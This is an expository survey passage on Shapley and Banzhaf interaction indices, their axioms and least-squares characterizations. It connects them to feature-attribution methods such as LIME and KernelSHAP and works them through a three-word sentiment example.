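In the three-word example, the Banzhaf value of "fails" is 0, the same as for a word that never affects the output, even though masking "fails" always changes the output. Its marginal contributions are −2 and −4 when "never" is masked and 2 and 4 when "never" is present, which average to 0. The Shapley value of 1/3 is hardly more informative, because a single score for "fails" cannot show that the word lowers the output without "never" and raises it with "never".

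Grabisch and Roubens (1999) objected, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, that any single-player score measures what a player adds on average but does not explain why that average is high or low. Two players may each be worth little alone and a lot together, or the reverse. An interaction index therefore scores groups as well as single players. Each index below is an average of a group's discrete derivatives, just as the Shapley and Banzhaf values are averages of a player's marginal contributions.

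### Owen's co-value and its rediscovery

Comparing v(i+j) with v(i) + v(j) is the simplest way to measure interaction, but it ignores the other players. In the example, the discrete derivative of "never" and "impress" is −2 when "fails" is masked and 2 when it is present. Any single number for the pair has to combine these two values.

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, proposed an average over all coalitions of the other players. Marichal and Mathonet report that Owen called it the "co-value" of the pair:

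co-value of i and j = Σ |T|!·(n−2−|T|)!/(n−1)! · [v(T+i+j) − v(T+i) − v(T+j) + v(T)], summed over all coalitions T without i and j

The weights are those of the Shapley value in a game with one player fewer, as if i and j always joined together.

Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda published the same formula in Japanese in 1993. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal (2006), in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, describe this as a rediscovery after twenty years. The rediscovery came from research on decisions with several criteria, where the players are criteria and v(S) is the weight of the set S of criteria (Marichal and Mathonet, 2007, *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*).

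In that field, criteria with a positive index combine roughly like a minimum, and those with a negative index combine roughly like a maximum, according to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018). If price and location interact positively, a hotel needs to do well on both to get a high rating. If they interact negatively, doing well on one is nearly enough. Words can interact in both ways. "Not" and "bad" are mild praise only as a pair, while "superb" adds little to a review that already contains "magnificent".

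The two lines of research were slow to connect. In 1999, Grabisch and Roubens wrote that, as far as they knew, cooperative game theory had never considered interaction, although Owen had introduced his co-value 27 years earlier.

### From pairs to groups

Roubens introduced the Banzhaf interaction index in 1996, and Grabisch extended the pair formula to groups of any size in 1997, which gave the Shapley interaction index. Write D(S, T) for the discrete derivative of the group S when the tokens in T are present and all other tokens outside S are masked. The two indices are

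Shapley interaction index of S = Σ |T|!·(n−|S|−|T|)!/(n−|S|+1)! · D(S, T)

Banzhaf interaction index of S = Σ 1/2^(n−|S|) · D(S, T)

both summed over all coalitions T of tokens outside S. For a single token they are the Shapley and Banzhaf values, and for a pair the Shapley interaction index is Owen's co-value.

Both formulas are shorter in terms of Möbius coefficients:

Shapley interaction index of S = Σ a(T) / (|T|−|S|+1), summed over all sets T that contain S

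Banzhaf interaction index of S = Σ (1/2)^(|T|−|S|) · a(T), summed over the same sets

As with single tokens, the weight of a(T) is the probability that the members of T outside S are all present. This probability is (1/2)^(|T|−|S|) at p = 1/2, and its average over p from 0 to 1 is 1/(|T|−|S|+1).

| Members of T outside S | Shapley weight of a(T) | Banzhaf weight of a(T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
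| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/1024 |

An effect that occurs only when twelve words are all present adds 1/11 of its size to the Shapley interaction score of every pair among them, but almost nothing to the Banzhaf interaction score. In a long text, a Banzhaf interaction score therefore mostly reflects effects that involve the pair and at most a few other tokens.

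For the pairs in the example, the two indices agree:

| Pair | Derivative, third word masked | Derivative, third word present | Shapley and Banzhaf interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| never, impress | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| fails, impress | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices always agree on pairs in a game with three players. Only one other player remains, so each index averages over two coalitions, one empty and one with a single member. The Shapley interaction index gives equal weight to every coalition size and the Banzhaf interaction index gives equal weight to every coalition, which are the same here because there is one coalition of each size. The triple scores 4 under both because no other players are left to average over.

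The 6 shows that "never" and "fails" strongly reinforce each other, which the single scores did not show. The two zeros are less trustworthy because each is the average of −2 and 2. Marichal and Mathonet describe the same cancellation in a majority vote among three players, which is how the three large members of the Nassau board decided. The derivative for any two members is 1 if the third votes no, because both must then vote yes to reach a majority, and −1 if the third votes yes, because either one's vote is then enough. These values average to 0 even though the two members always interact. They would not cancel at any participation probability other than 1/2.

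With four players the indices can differ. Suppose a model recognizes a name of four tokens, which raises the output by 12, and nothing else affects the output. The interaction between any two of the tokens then depends on how many of the four the model needs to see:

| Tokens needed | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction |
|---|---|---|
| all 4 | 4 | 3 |
| any 3 | 0 | 3 |
| any 2 | 0 | −3 |
| any 1 | −4 | −3 |

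When any three of the four tokens are enough, the derivative of two tokens is 0 with both other tokens masked, 12 with either one present, and −12 with both present. The Banzhaf interaction is (0 + 12 + 12 − 12)/4 = 3. The Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the Shapley interaction is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

When the output depends only on how many tokens are present, the terms for neighboring coalition sizes cancel in the Shapley interaction index, leaving the contribution of the last token to arrive minus that of the first, divided by n − 1. Both contributions are zero whether the model needs two of the four tokens or three, so the index is zero in both cases, even though two tokens are closer to being substitutes in the first case and complements in the second. The Banzhaf interaction differs between these cases, but it is the same for a model that needs three tokens and one that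 needs all four.

### The recursive axiom

Grabisch and Roubens wanted to derive both indices from axioms, as others had done for individual scores. Linearity and symmetry carry over directly to groups. For groups, the dummy axiom also requires that a token that adds the same amount to every coalition have zero interaction with any group of other tokens.

Discrete derivatives appear because of the requirement that if token i never affects the output, every group containing i must score 0. By linearity, the score is a weighted sum of the values v(T), so the weights of each coalition with i and the same coalition without i must cancel. Repeating the argument for every member of the group produces the alternating signs of the discrete derivative.

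These axioms do not determine the weight of each derivative, and the weights for pairs can be unrelated to the weights for single tokens. Grabisch and Roubens connect them with the recursive axiom, which requires the score of a group S containing j to equal the score of S without j in a game where j is always present, minus the score of S without j in a game where j is always absent.

The interaction between "never" and "fails" is the single score of "never" when "fails" is always present, minus its score when "fails" is always absent. With "fails" present, the contributions of "never" are 3 and 5, which average 4. With "fails" absent, they are −1 and −3, which average −2. The interaction is therefore 4 − (−2) = 6. Triples are calculated from pairs in the same way. "Never" and "fails" score 8 with "impress" present and 4 without it, so the triple scores 8 − 4 = 4.

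Given a rule for scoring single tokens, the recursive axiom determines the scores of all groups. Together with linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, it gives the Shapley interaction index if the single-token scores satisfy efficiency, and the Banzhaf interaction index if they satisfy 2-efficiency.

Grabisch and Roubens also give a version based on merging and prove it equivalent under the other axioms. For a pair, the interaction is the merged token's score minus the scores of the two individual tokens, each computed with the other removed. "Never fails" scores 1 as one token. "Never" scores −2 in the game without "fails", and "fails" scores −3 in the game without "never". The interaction is again 1 − (−2) − (−3) = 6.

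Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, find the axiom less natural than the original Shapley axioms, because its role is to make the index unique. Fujimoto and colleagues call it technical and "tailor-made", and replace it with a condition on partnerships. A partnership is a group whose members have no effect until all of them are present, like the name that needs all four tokens. The condition requires the interaction within a partnership to equal the score the partnership would receive if it were merged into one token. For the name, both are 12. Replacing the axiom with this condition gives the same two indices.

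The Banzhaf interaction index also has a characterization that uses neither condition. Grabisch and Roubens extend 2-efficiency to groups by requiring that, if the analyst merges i and j, the merged token's interaction with a group equal the sum of the interactions that i and j had with it. They also require that the score of the group of all players be its discrete derivative. The Shapley interaction index fails the merging condition, as the name that needs all four tokens shows. If the analyst merges its last two tokens, the first token's interaction with the merged token is 6 under both indices. The first token's separate interactions with those two tokens were 3 and 3 under the Banzhaf index, which sum to 6, but 4 and 4 under the Shapley index, which sum to 8.

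### Cardinal-probabilistic indices

Fujimoto and colleagues place both indices in a larger class, the cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices. Each index in this class takes a weighted average of a group's discrete derivatives. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and depend only on the numbers of tokens involved. For single tokens, these indices are the semivalues of Dubey, Neyman and Weber.

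The theorem about semivalues extends to groups. Every index in the class is an average, over some probability distribution on p, of the expected derivative when each token outside the group is present with probability p. The distribution may differ for each group size. The table shows five of these indices and their scores for "never" and "fails".

| Index | Distribution of p for groups of s tokens | Score of never, fails |
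|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | always 0 | 4 |
| Banzhaf interaction | always 1/2 | 6 |
| Shapley interaction | uniform from 0 to 1 | 6 |
| Chaining interaction | largest of s uniform draws | 6.7 |
| Co-Möbius coefficient | always 1 | 8 |

The co-Möbius coefficient is the counterpart of the Möbius coefficient, with all other tokens present instead of masked. In *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, Marichal and Roubens introduced the chaining index, which also extends the Shapley value. It differs from the Shapley interaction index in how the tokens of a group S are added when tokens arrive at random times. In the Shapley interaction index, the whole group arrives at one random moment, and its derivative is averaged over the tokens already there. In the chaining index, the members arrive separately, and the derivative is taken when the last one arrives.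 More outsiders are usually present by then, so the chaining index gives a higher weight to the effects of large groups, with a(T) multiplied by |S|/|T| in the score of S.

When the effects are Möbius coefficients, this is also the group score that Zheng and colleagues proposed for phrases. Gevaert and Saeys label the chaining formula as the Shapley interaction index, so applying it to the example gives 6.7 instead of 6.

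Grabisch and Roubens show that, under the recursive axiom, the weights depend only on |T| and on n − |S|, the number of tokens outside the group, so p has the same distribution for every group size. The analyst therefore masks the surrounding text in the same way whether the score is for one word, a pair or a longer phrase. This is sensible if the scores are to be comparable, and it makes the axiom look less artificial than its critics suggest. The chaining index violates the axiom, as does an index from the 2007 paper by Marichal and Mathonet. In the 2007 index, p is more tightly concentrated around 1/2 for larger groups. For two tokens of the name that needs all four, it gives about 3.4, between the Banzhaf score of 3 and the Shapley score of 4.

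### Why the scores do not add up to the output

The full three-word input scores 3, but the scores of all groups together come to much more:

| Scores | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over single words | 3 | 2 |
| Sum over pairs | 6 | 6 |
| Triple | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 12 |

Tsai and colleagues explain why the scores of the Shapley interaction index generally don't add up to v(all tokens) − v(no tokens). Its scores for single tokens are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to this difference, so adding the group scores gives the right total only if those scores sum to zero. For the Banzhaf interaction index, even the single-token scores usually don't add up to this difference.

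The excess comes from repeated counting, since the effect of 4 that needs all three words contributes to the scores of each word, each pair and the triple. The excess grows quickly with the number of tokens an effect needs. If an effect of 1 needs ten tokens, the scores of those tokens and all their subgroups add up to 186 under the Shapley interaction index and about 58 under the Banzhaf interaction index.

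The scores are still correct despite this repeated counting. Gevaert and Saeys argue that, in game theory, an interaction index gives extra information about the players rather than dividing the proceeds again. It would make no sense to pay i and j separately and then again as a pair. The repeated counting also loses no information, since a complete set of interaction scores is another way of writing down the game, as Grabisch and Roubens note. For example, subtracting half of the triple's score from the Banzhaf interaction of "never" and "fails" gives 6 − 2 = 4, their Möbius coefficient.

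An analyst therefore cannot calculate single-token scores, append the pair scores, and read the result as a breakdown of the output. Gevaert and Saeys see good reason to want such a breakdown in machine learning, because a model's output can contain effects of both single tokens and groups. Such a breakdown requires the single-token scores to change when pairs are included, as they do in later indices such as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap.

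## Weighted Banzhaf scores as the best simple approximation of a game, 1992 to 2011

One way to score tokens and pairs together is to find the simple formula that best predicts the output on masked inputs. An additive formula assigns a number to each token and predicts the output as a constant plus the numbers of the unmasked tokens. A pairwise formula also assigns a number to each pair, which it adds when both tokens are unmasked. Neither can match all 2ⁿ outputs in general, so the best numbers depend on how the analyst measures the error. The numbers that minimize the squared error averaged over random masks are closely related to weighted Banzhaf values.

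### The best additive fit

In 1992 Hammer and Holzman, in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, treated a game as a function of n variables. The variable xᵢ is 1 if player i is in the coalition and 0 if not. They looked for the additive formula

c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

with the smallest sum of squared errors over all 2ⁿ coalitions, each counted once. They proved that the slope cᵢ is the Banzhaf value of player i.

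The proof uses only averages. Changing c₀ cannot improve the best fit, so the fit's errors average to zero over all coalitions. Changing cᵢ cannot improve it either, and cᵢ affects only the coalitions that contain i, so the errors also average to zero over those coalitions, and therefore over the coalitions without i. The game and the fit thus have the same average over coalitions with i and the same average over coalitions without i. The difference between these two averages is the Banzhaf value of i in the game and cᵢ in the fit, so cᵢ equals the Banzhaf value.

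In the three-word example, where x, y and z stand for "never", "fails" and "impress", the best additive fit is −1 + x + z. Its slopes are the Banzhaf values 1, 0 and 1. The fit is poor. It predicts 1 for the full input, which scores 3, and 0 for "impress" alone, which scores 2.

Engineers had found much the same result earlier. R. P. Coleman (not the sociologist who reinvented Banzhaf's index) worked out the best additive fit for switching circuits in 1961. In 1965, Kaplan and Winder identified the fit's coefficients with the Chow parameters, numbers that engineers already used to describe such circuits. Hammer and Holzman regard this observation as essentially equivalent to their result about voting power.

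They also considered a fit that must match the game exactly on the empty and full coalitions, which makes the slopes add up to v(all tokens) − v(no tokens). This constraint shifts every Banzhaf value by the same amount. In the example, the values add up to 2 instead of 3, so each rises by 1/3, to 4/3, 1/3 and 4/3. These equal the Shapley values because the game has only three players. With more than three players, the fit must also weight the other coalitions unequally to give the Shapley values, as Charnes and colleagues had shown in 1985. With four tokens, for example, a coalition of two counts half as much as a coalition of one or three.

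Without those weights, the equal shift can give a nonzero score to a word that never affects the output. If the analyst adds such a word to the original three, the missing 1 is divided among four words, and the irrelevant word scores 1/4. Hammer and Holzman call this a serious drawback.

### Counting coalitions by their probability

The equal-weight fit has to do as well on nearly empty inputs as on nearly complete ones. Ding, Lax and colleagues (2008), in *Formulas for approximating pseudo-Boolean random variables*, instead weighted each coalition by a probability. If every token stays independently with probability p, the weight is

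w(S) = p^|S| · (1−p)^(n−|S|)

and the best fit minimizes the expected squared error on a randomly masked input. Marichal and Mathonet built their weighted interaction index from this problem. They allow each token its own probability, but a common p keeps the formulas shorter.

The derivation starts from a weighted inner product of two functions f and g, which is the expected value of their product:

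⟨f, g⟩ = Σ w(S) · f(S) · g(S), summed over all coalitions S

Two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is 0. The best fit from a class of formulas is the orthogonal projection of the game onto that class, so its error is orthogonal to every formula in the class. Otherwise, adding a small multiple of some formula to the fit would reduce the error.

Projections are easy to compute in a basis of functions that are orthogonal to each other and have average square 1. Ding, Lax and colleagues (2010) found a very simple one for independent tokens. For each set S, take

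b_S = product of (xᵢ − p)/√(p(1−p)) over the tokens i in S

with b_S = 1 for the empty set. Each factor has mean 0 and variance 1. Because the tokens are independent, the expected value of a product of factors for different tokens is the product of their expected values. If S and T differ, some token belongs to only one of them, and its factor contributes an average of 0, so b_S and b_T are orthogonal.

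The best fit with groups of at most k tokens is then

f_k = Σ ⟨v, b_S⟩ · b_S, summed over all sets S with at most k members

Raising k from 1 to 2 adds terms for the pairs and leaves the other terms as they were. Collecting the square roots into the coefficient gives a more readable form:

f_k = Σ I_p(S) · (product of xᵢ − p over the tokens in S), summed over the same sets

The number I_p(S) is the weighted Banzhaf interaction index of S. Multiplying out the products leaves the coefficients of the largest groups unchanged, so the index of a pair is its coefficient in the best pairwise fit, and the index of a triple is its coefficient in the best fit with groups of up to three. For p = 1/2, the indices of single tokens are Hammer and Holzman's slopes, and *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* (Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, 2000) extended the result to groups of any size.

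### Why the coefficient measures interaction

For a single token i, the definition reduces to the expected value of v · (xᵢ − p), divided by p(1−p). The factor xᵢ − p equals 1 − p when the token is present, which has probability p, and −p when it is absent, which has probability 1 − p. The expected product is therefore p(1−p) times the difference between the expected output with i and the expected output without i. Dividing by p(1−p) leaves that difference, which is the weighted Banzhaf value of i. The formula is a covariance divided by a variance, which is the slope in a simple regression of v on xᵢ. A multiple regression normally has to separate the effects of correlated variables, but independently masked tokens are uncorrelated, so each slope can be computed separately.

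Repeating the step for every member of a group turns the difference into a discrete derivative. With D(S, T) for the derivative of S in the presence of T, as before,

I_p(S) = Σ p^|T| · (1−p)^(n−|S|−|T|) · D(S, T), summed over all coalitions T of tokens outside S

In terms of Möbius coefficients, this is

I_p(S) = Σ p^(|T|−|S|) · a(T), summed over all sets T that contain S

The index is 4 + 4p for the pair "never" and "fails", as in the merging example, and −2 + 4p for each of the other two pairs. For the triple, it is 4 for every p.

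The index is also a partial derivative of Owen's multilinear extension. Marichal and Mathonet compare the formula for f_k with the Taylor expansion of the extension around the point where every probability is p. The extension contains no squares, so the expansion ends after finitely many terms and is exact, and those terms are the same products of xᵢ − p. Their coefficients, the partial derivatives at p, must then equal I_p(S). For the example at p = 1/2, the expansion is

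(x − ½) + (z − ½) + 6(x − ½)(y − ½) + 4(x − ½)(y − ½)(z − ½)

The average output is 0, so there is no constant. For the full input, the four terms are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3.

Expanding around another point converts the scores at one p into the scores at any other p. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the interaction of "never" and "fails" from 6 to 6 + 0.2·4 = 6.8. The score of "never" changes from 1 to 1 + 0.2·6 + 0.04·4 = 2.36. The term 0.04·4 comes from the triple, so an analyst who had kept only the single and pair scores would get 2.2.

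These results depend on masking tokens independently. Hammer and Holzman proved that the best fit has the same average derivatives as the game for every group of players up to the size the fit allows. Ding and colleagues showed in 2008 that this still holds with weights that treat the players as independent, but not with arbitrary weights.

If a new masking rate between 0 and 1 is drawn for each input, as in the Shapley value, tokens are no longer masked independently. Under those weights, the average marginal contributions in the example are the Shapley values 4/3, 1/3 and 4/3, but the slopes of the best additive fit are 1.2, 0.2 and 1.2. The Shapley value is the average of the best slopes over all p, which is not the same as the best slope for the averaged weights.

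### A majority vote among three

Marichal and Mathonet use the three-person majority game to show how the weight changes an interaction. A motion passes if at least two of the three vote yes, so the game is

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃

The interaction between any two players is 1 − 2p, where p is the third player's probability of voting yes. It is zero only at p = 1/2, the case described in the previous section. At p = 0.9 it is −0.8, because the two players can usually replace each other, and at p = 0.1 it is 0.8, because they usually need each other.

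A text model behaves in the same way if any two of three similar phrases are enough for it to classify a review as positive. An analyst who masks few words will report that two of these phrases are redundant, one who masks most words will report that they reinforce each other, and both will be right about the inputs they used.

### Averaging over the probabilities

An analyst with no reason to prefer one p can average the index over all values of p. Marichal and Mathonet show that the result for groups follows the same pattern as for single tokens. Averaging over one p shared by all tokens gives the Shapley interaction index, and averaging over a separate probability for each token gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

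For the name that needs all four of its tokens, the interaction of two tokens is 12 times the probability that the other two are present. If the tokens share one probability p, this is 12p², which averages 4, the Shapley score found earlier. If each token has its own probability, the average is 12/4 = 3, the Banzhaf score found earlier.

Grabisch and colleagues relate the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices geometrically. Each combination of probabilities is a point in an n-dimensional cube. The Banzhaf interactions are the partial derivatives of the multilinear extension at the cube's center. The Shapley interaction index averages the derivatives along the diagonal from the corner where all probabilities are 0 to the corner where all are 1. Each point on the diagonal between the two corners corresponds to one weighted Banzhaf index.

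The Banzhaf average needs weaker assumptions than the Shapley average. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, points out that the Banzhaf index fixes only the mean of each voter's probability, whereas the Shapley index requires the common probability to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

In the three-word example, the score of "never" averages 4/3, its Shapley value, when the common p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If p is instead 0 or 1 with equal chance, the score averages 2, although the mean of p is still 1/2. An analyst who reports Shapley scores therefore needs a reason for choosing a uniform distribution of masking rates.

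### From pairs back to single tokens

The best pairwise fit is usually written without the centered terms xᵢ − p:

e₀ + Σ eᵢxᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

For the example at p = 1/2, multiplying out the constant, single and pair terms of the expansion gives

0.5 − 2x − 3y + z + 6xy

The constant is 0.5, and the coefficients of "never", "fails" and "impress" are −2, −3 and 1. The pair "never" and "fails" has a coefficient of 6, and the other two pairs have 0. Tsai and colleagues later called these p = 1/2 coefficients the Faith-Banzhaf index. The pair coefficients are the Banzhaf interactions, but the single-token coefficients are not the Banzhaf values, which are 1, 0 and 1 and give "never" the opposite sign.

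The rule that connects them is

weighted Banzhaf value of i = eᵢ + p · Σ eᵢⱼ, summed over all other tokens j

The rule follows from what the coefficients mean. In the fitted game, adding i to a coalition changes the output by eᵢ plus eᵢⱼ for every j already in the coalition. Each j is in the coalition with probability p, so the expected change is eᵢ plus p times the sum of the eᵢⱼ, which is the right-hand side of the rule. With p = ½, the rule gives −2 + ½·6 = 1 for "never", −3 + ½·6 = 0 for "fails", and 1 + 0 = 1 for "impress".

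Baniecki and colleagues use the rule to turn pairwise explanations of image-text models into ordinary heat maps, and they prove that it gives the weighted Banzhaf values of the fitted game. It also gives those of the original game. The error of the best pairwise fit is orthogonal to all pairwise formulas, including additive ones, which are pairwise formulas whose pair coefficients are all 0. Removing that error therefore does not change the best additive fit. Since the slopes of this fit are the weighted Banzhaf values, the original game and its pairwise fit have the same values. Similarly, one can find the point nearest to a lamp on a line on the floor by first going straight down to the floor and then taking the shortest path to the line.

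The argument also works if the analyst includes only some pairs, as long as every token has its own term. The fit and the rule must use the same p. Applying the rule with p = 0.7 to the fit for p = 0.5 gives "never" a score of 2.2 instead of 2.36. Fitting to a limited sample of masks gives an estimate, because the tokens in a sample are never perfectly uncorrelated.

The coefficient eᵢ is the fit's prediction of token i's effect when all other tokens are masked. This can be far from the actual effect, especially when p is high, because nearly empty inputs then have little weight. "Never" alone lowers the score by 1, but its coefficient is −2 at p = 0.5 and −2.96 at p = 0.7. In the majority game at p = 0.9, each player's coefficient is 1.62, although a single yes vote doesn't change the outcome. Each player's weighted Banzhaf value is 1.62 − 0.9·1.6 = 0.18.

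Negative coefficients can also appear where no token has a negative effect. If an output rises by 1 only when three particular tokens are all present, Hammer and Holzman's formula for the best pairwise fit gives

1/8 − ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

A reader could conclude that each token alone lowers the output, though none does. The additive fit is less accurate, but it keeps some properties of the game that the pairwise fit loses. If a token never lowers the output, its Banzhaf value is at least 0, and if it always contributes at least as much as another token, its Banzhaf value is at least as high.

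The confusion comes from measuring effects from the fully masked input. The centered form uses xᵢ − p instead of xᵢ. It makes the same predictions, but each token's coefficient is its weighted Banzhaf value. An analyst who publishes a table of single and pair scores should therefore state which form the table uses.

The next table compares the predictions of the fits at two values of p.

| Words kept | Score v(S) | Additive, p = 0.5 | Additive, p = 0.7 | Pairwise, p = 0.5 | Pairwise, p = 0.7 |
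|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1 | −2.74 | 0.5 | 1.37 |
| never | −1 | 0 | −0.38 | −1.5 | −1.59 |
| fails | −2 | −1 | −1.38 | −2.5 | −2.59 |
| impress | 2 | 0 | −1.58 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| never, fails | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| never, impress | −1 | 1 | 0.78 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| fails, impress | −2 | 0 | −0.22 | −1.5 | −1.75 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 1 | 2.14 | 2.5 | 2.89 |

At p = 0.5, the pairwise fit omits the triple's term, 4(x − ½)(y − ½)(z − ½), which is either 0.5 or −0.5 for every coalition. The fit therefore misses every score by exactly 0.5, and it predicts 2.5 for the full input instead of 3. At p = 0.7, it misses the full input's score by only 0.11 but the empty input's by 1.37. The fit is not exact on the full input for any p strictly between 0 and 1, so its coefficients divide up its own prediction rather than the actual output.

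### How much of the output a fit explains

The orthogonal basis also measures how good a fit is. The variance of the output over random masks is a sum with one term for each group of tokens:

variance of v = Σ I_p(S)² · (p(1−p))^|S|, summed over all non-empty sets S

R², the share of variance that the best fit explains, is the fraction of this sum that comes from groups of the permitted sizes. At p = 1/2, the variance in the example is 3. The single words contribute (1² + 0² + 1²)/4 = 0.5, the pairs 6²/16 = 2.25, and the triple 4²/64 = 0.25. The additive fit therefore explains 0.5/3 = 1/6 of the variance, and the pairwise fit explains (0.5 + 2.25)/3 = 11/12.

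| p | Single words | Pairs | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.2% | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 26.7% | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.7 | 45.1% | 51.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.9 | 83.0% | 16.6% | 0.4% |

Every row uses the same game. Each additional token in a group multiplies the group's term by p(1−p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.9, so interactions count for less when the analyst masks few tokens or nearly all of them. A high share means only that the fit is good on the inputs produced at that p, so comparing shares across different p is poor evidence about which p gives the better explanation. At p = 0.9, for example, the additive fit explains 83 percent of the variance but predicts −5.8 for the empty input, whose actual score is 0.

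The effect is larger for larger groups. Suppose the output changes only when eight particular tokens are all present. At p = 0.5, single tokens and pairs together explain 14 percent of the variance, and at p = 0.9 they explain 93 percent. If a long quotation affects the output only when it is complete, a pairwise explanation of it would therefore score very poorly at p = 0.5 and very well at p = 0.9.

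However, a higher p does not always make single scores fit better. In the majority game, the additive fit explains 75 percent of the variance at p = 0.5 but only 32 percent at p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, the other players usually all vote yes, so losing one vote rarely changes the result. The single scores are therefore close to 0, and most of the remaining variance comes from pairs. At p = 0.5, all of the remaining 25 percent comes from the triple.

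Marichal and Mathonet also use the terms of this sum to compare different games. They multiply I_p(S) by (p(1−p))^(|S|/2) and divide by the standard deviation of the output. The result is a correlation between −1 and 1, whose square is the share of variance that belongs to the group S. For "never" and "fails" at p = 1/2, the correlation is 0.87, and its square is the 75 percent in the table. Adding a constant to the output or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so an analyst can compare interactions across two models whose scores have different ranges. Switching from logits to probabilities can still change the correlation.

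## Machine learning adopts Shapley values and disputes how to extend them, 2016 to 2023

In 2016, researchers again fitted a simple formula to masked inputs, this time to check whether a classifier deserves trust. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) applied this method, called LIME, to a model that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The model was right on 94 percent of the held-out test posts, but LIME showed that for one post it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class.

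### LIME as a regression

LIME masks random sets of words, or of connected image regions, and records the probability that the model gives to the class in question. It then fits an additive formula g to these outputs by minimizing

Σ π(S) · (v(S) − g(S))², summed over the sampled coalitions S

LIME weights each masked input by π(S) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is a width the analyst chooses. LIME scores at most K words to keep the explanation readable.

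The weight favors inputs close to the original because Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the formula to be accurate near the input it explains, even if it fails elsewhere. A high participation probability p has the same purpose, and in one case the two are equivalent. Write each coalition as a list of ones and zeros, and let D be the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists. Then D² is the number of masked tokens, and each further masked token multiplies the weight by exp(−1/σ²). When tokens stay independently with probability p, each further masked token multiplies the probability of the coalition by (1 − p)/p. The weights are therefore proportional if

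p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²))

With this distance, fitting LIME to all coalitions without the limit K gives weighted Banzhaf values. A kernel width of 1.09, for example, corresponds to p = 0.7. A very wide kernel gives nearly the Banzhaf value, and a very narrow one gives nearly the leave-one-out score.

LIME as published differs from this because it uses cosine distance between texts, draws the number of words to keep at random, and first selects K words. Its scores are therefore closely related to weighted Banzhaf values but not identical to them.

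### The weights that give Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were a matter of guesswork. They kept the regression and worked out which weights make its slopes equal the Shapley values. Writing C(n, k) for the number of coalitions with k of the n tokens, the answer is

π(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|))

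For the empty and the full input, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the formula must match these two outputs exactly. In practice, the analyst sets the constant to v(no tokens), writes one score as the total minus the others, and estimates the rest by ordinary weighted regression. This method is called KernelSHAP. While preparing the paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that econometricians had already published an equivalent result.

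LIME's weights rise steadily as a coalition approaches the full input, whereas the Shapley weights are symmetric in coalition size and highest for the smallest and largest coalitions. With 20 tokens, the 20 single-token coalitions have a total weight of 1, while the 184,756 ten-token coalitions have a total weight of 0.19. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that replacing LIME's exponential weights with the Shapley weights significantly changes how the scores divide up nonlinear effects.

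### Why Shapley values became the default

Lundberg and Lee also offered a reason to want Shapley values. They named three properties that an additive explanation should have:

- local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the model's output for the full input
- missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input scores 0
- consistency: if a model changes so that a token contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, its score does not fall

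Only the Shapley values have all three properties. An analyst could therefore cite a theorem to justify the choice of method and report scores that account for the whole prediction.

Weighted Banzhaf values satisfy missingness and consistency for every p, because they average marginal contributions with nonnegative weights. Only local accuracy, another term for efficiency, excludes them. The argument for Shapley values is therefore only as strong as the case for requiring scores to sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline.

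In *WeightedSHAP* (2022), Kwon and Zou disputed the case for efficiency when only the ranking of features matters, because multiplying all Shapley values by the same positive constant breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged. They also simulated a linear model with 100 equally correlated features and revealed the features in order of their scores. The prediction approached its final value faster in the leave-one-out order than in the Shapley order, and the gap was larger at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.2. The Shapley order is therefore not always the best, though a linear model is a narrow test. Kwon and Zou also warn that relying on a single coalition size can make scores unstable.

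The theorem guarantees uniqueness only for a given game, and the same model yields different games depending on how missing features are filled in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP by default fills them in from reference data, and so assumes that the features are independent.

### Subtracting half of each pair

Efficiency became harder to satisfy when researchers also wanted scores for pairs, because adding Shapley interactions to Shapley values counts some effects more than once. For decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues fixed this by keeping the pair scores and subtracting half of each from the Shapley values of its two members. In the three-word example, "never" falls from 4/3 to 4/3 − ½·6 = −5/3, "fails" falls from 1/3 to −8/3, and "impress" stays at 4/3. These values and the pair scores of 6, 0 and 0 add up to 3, the score of the full input.

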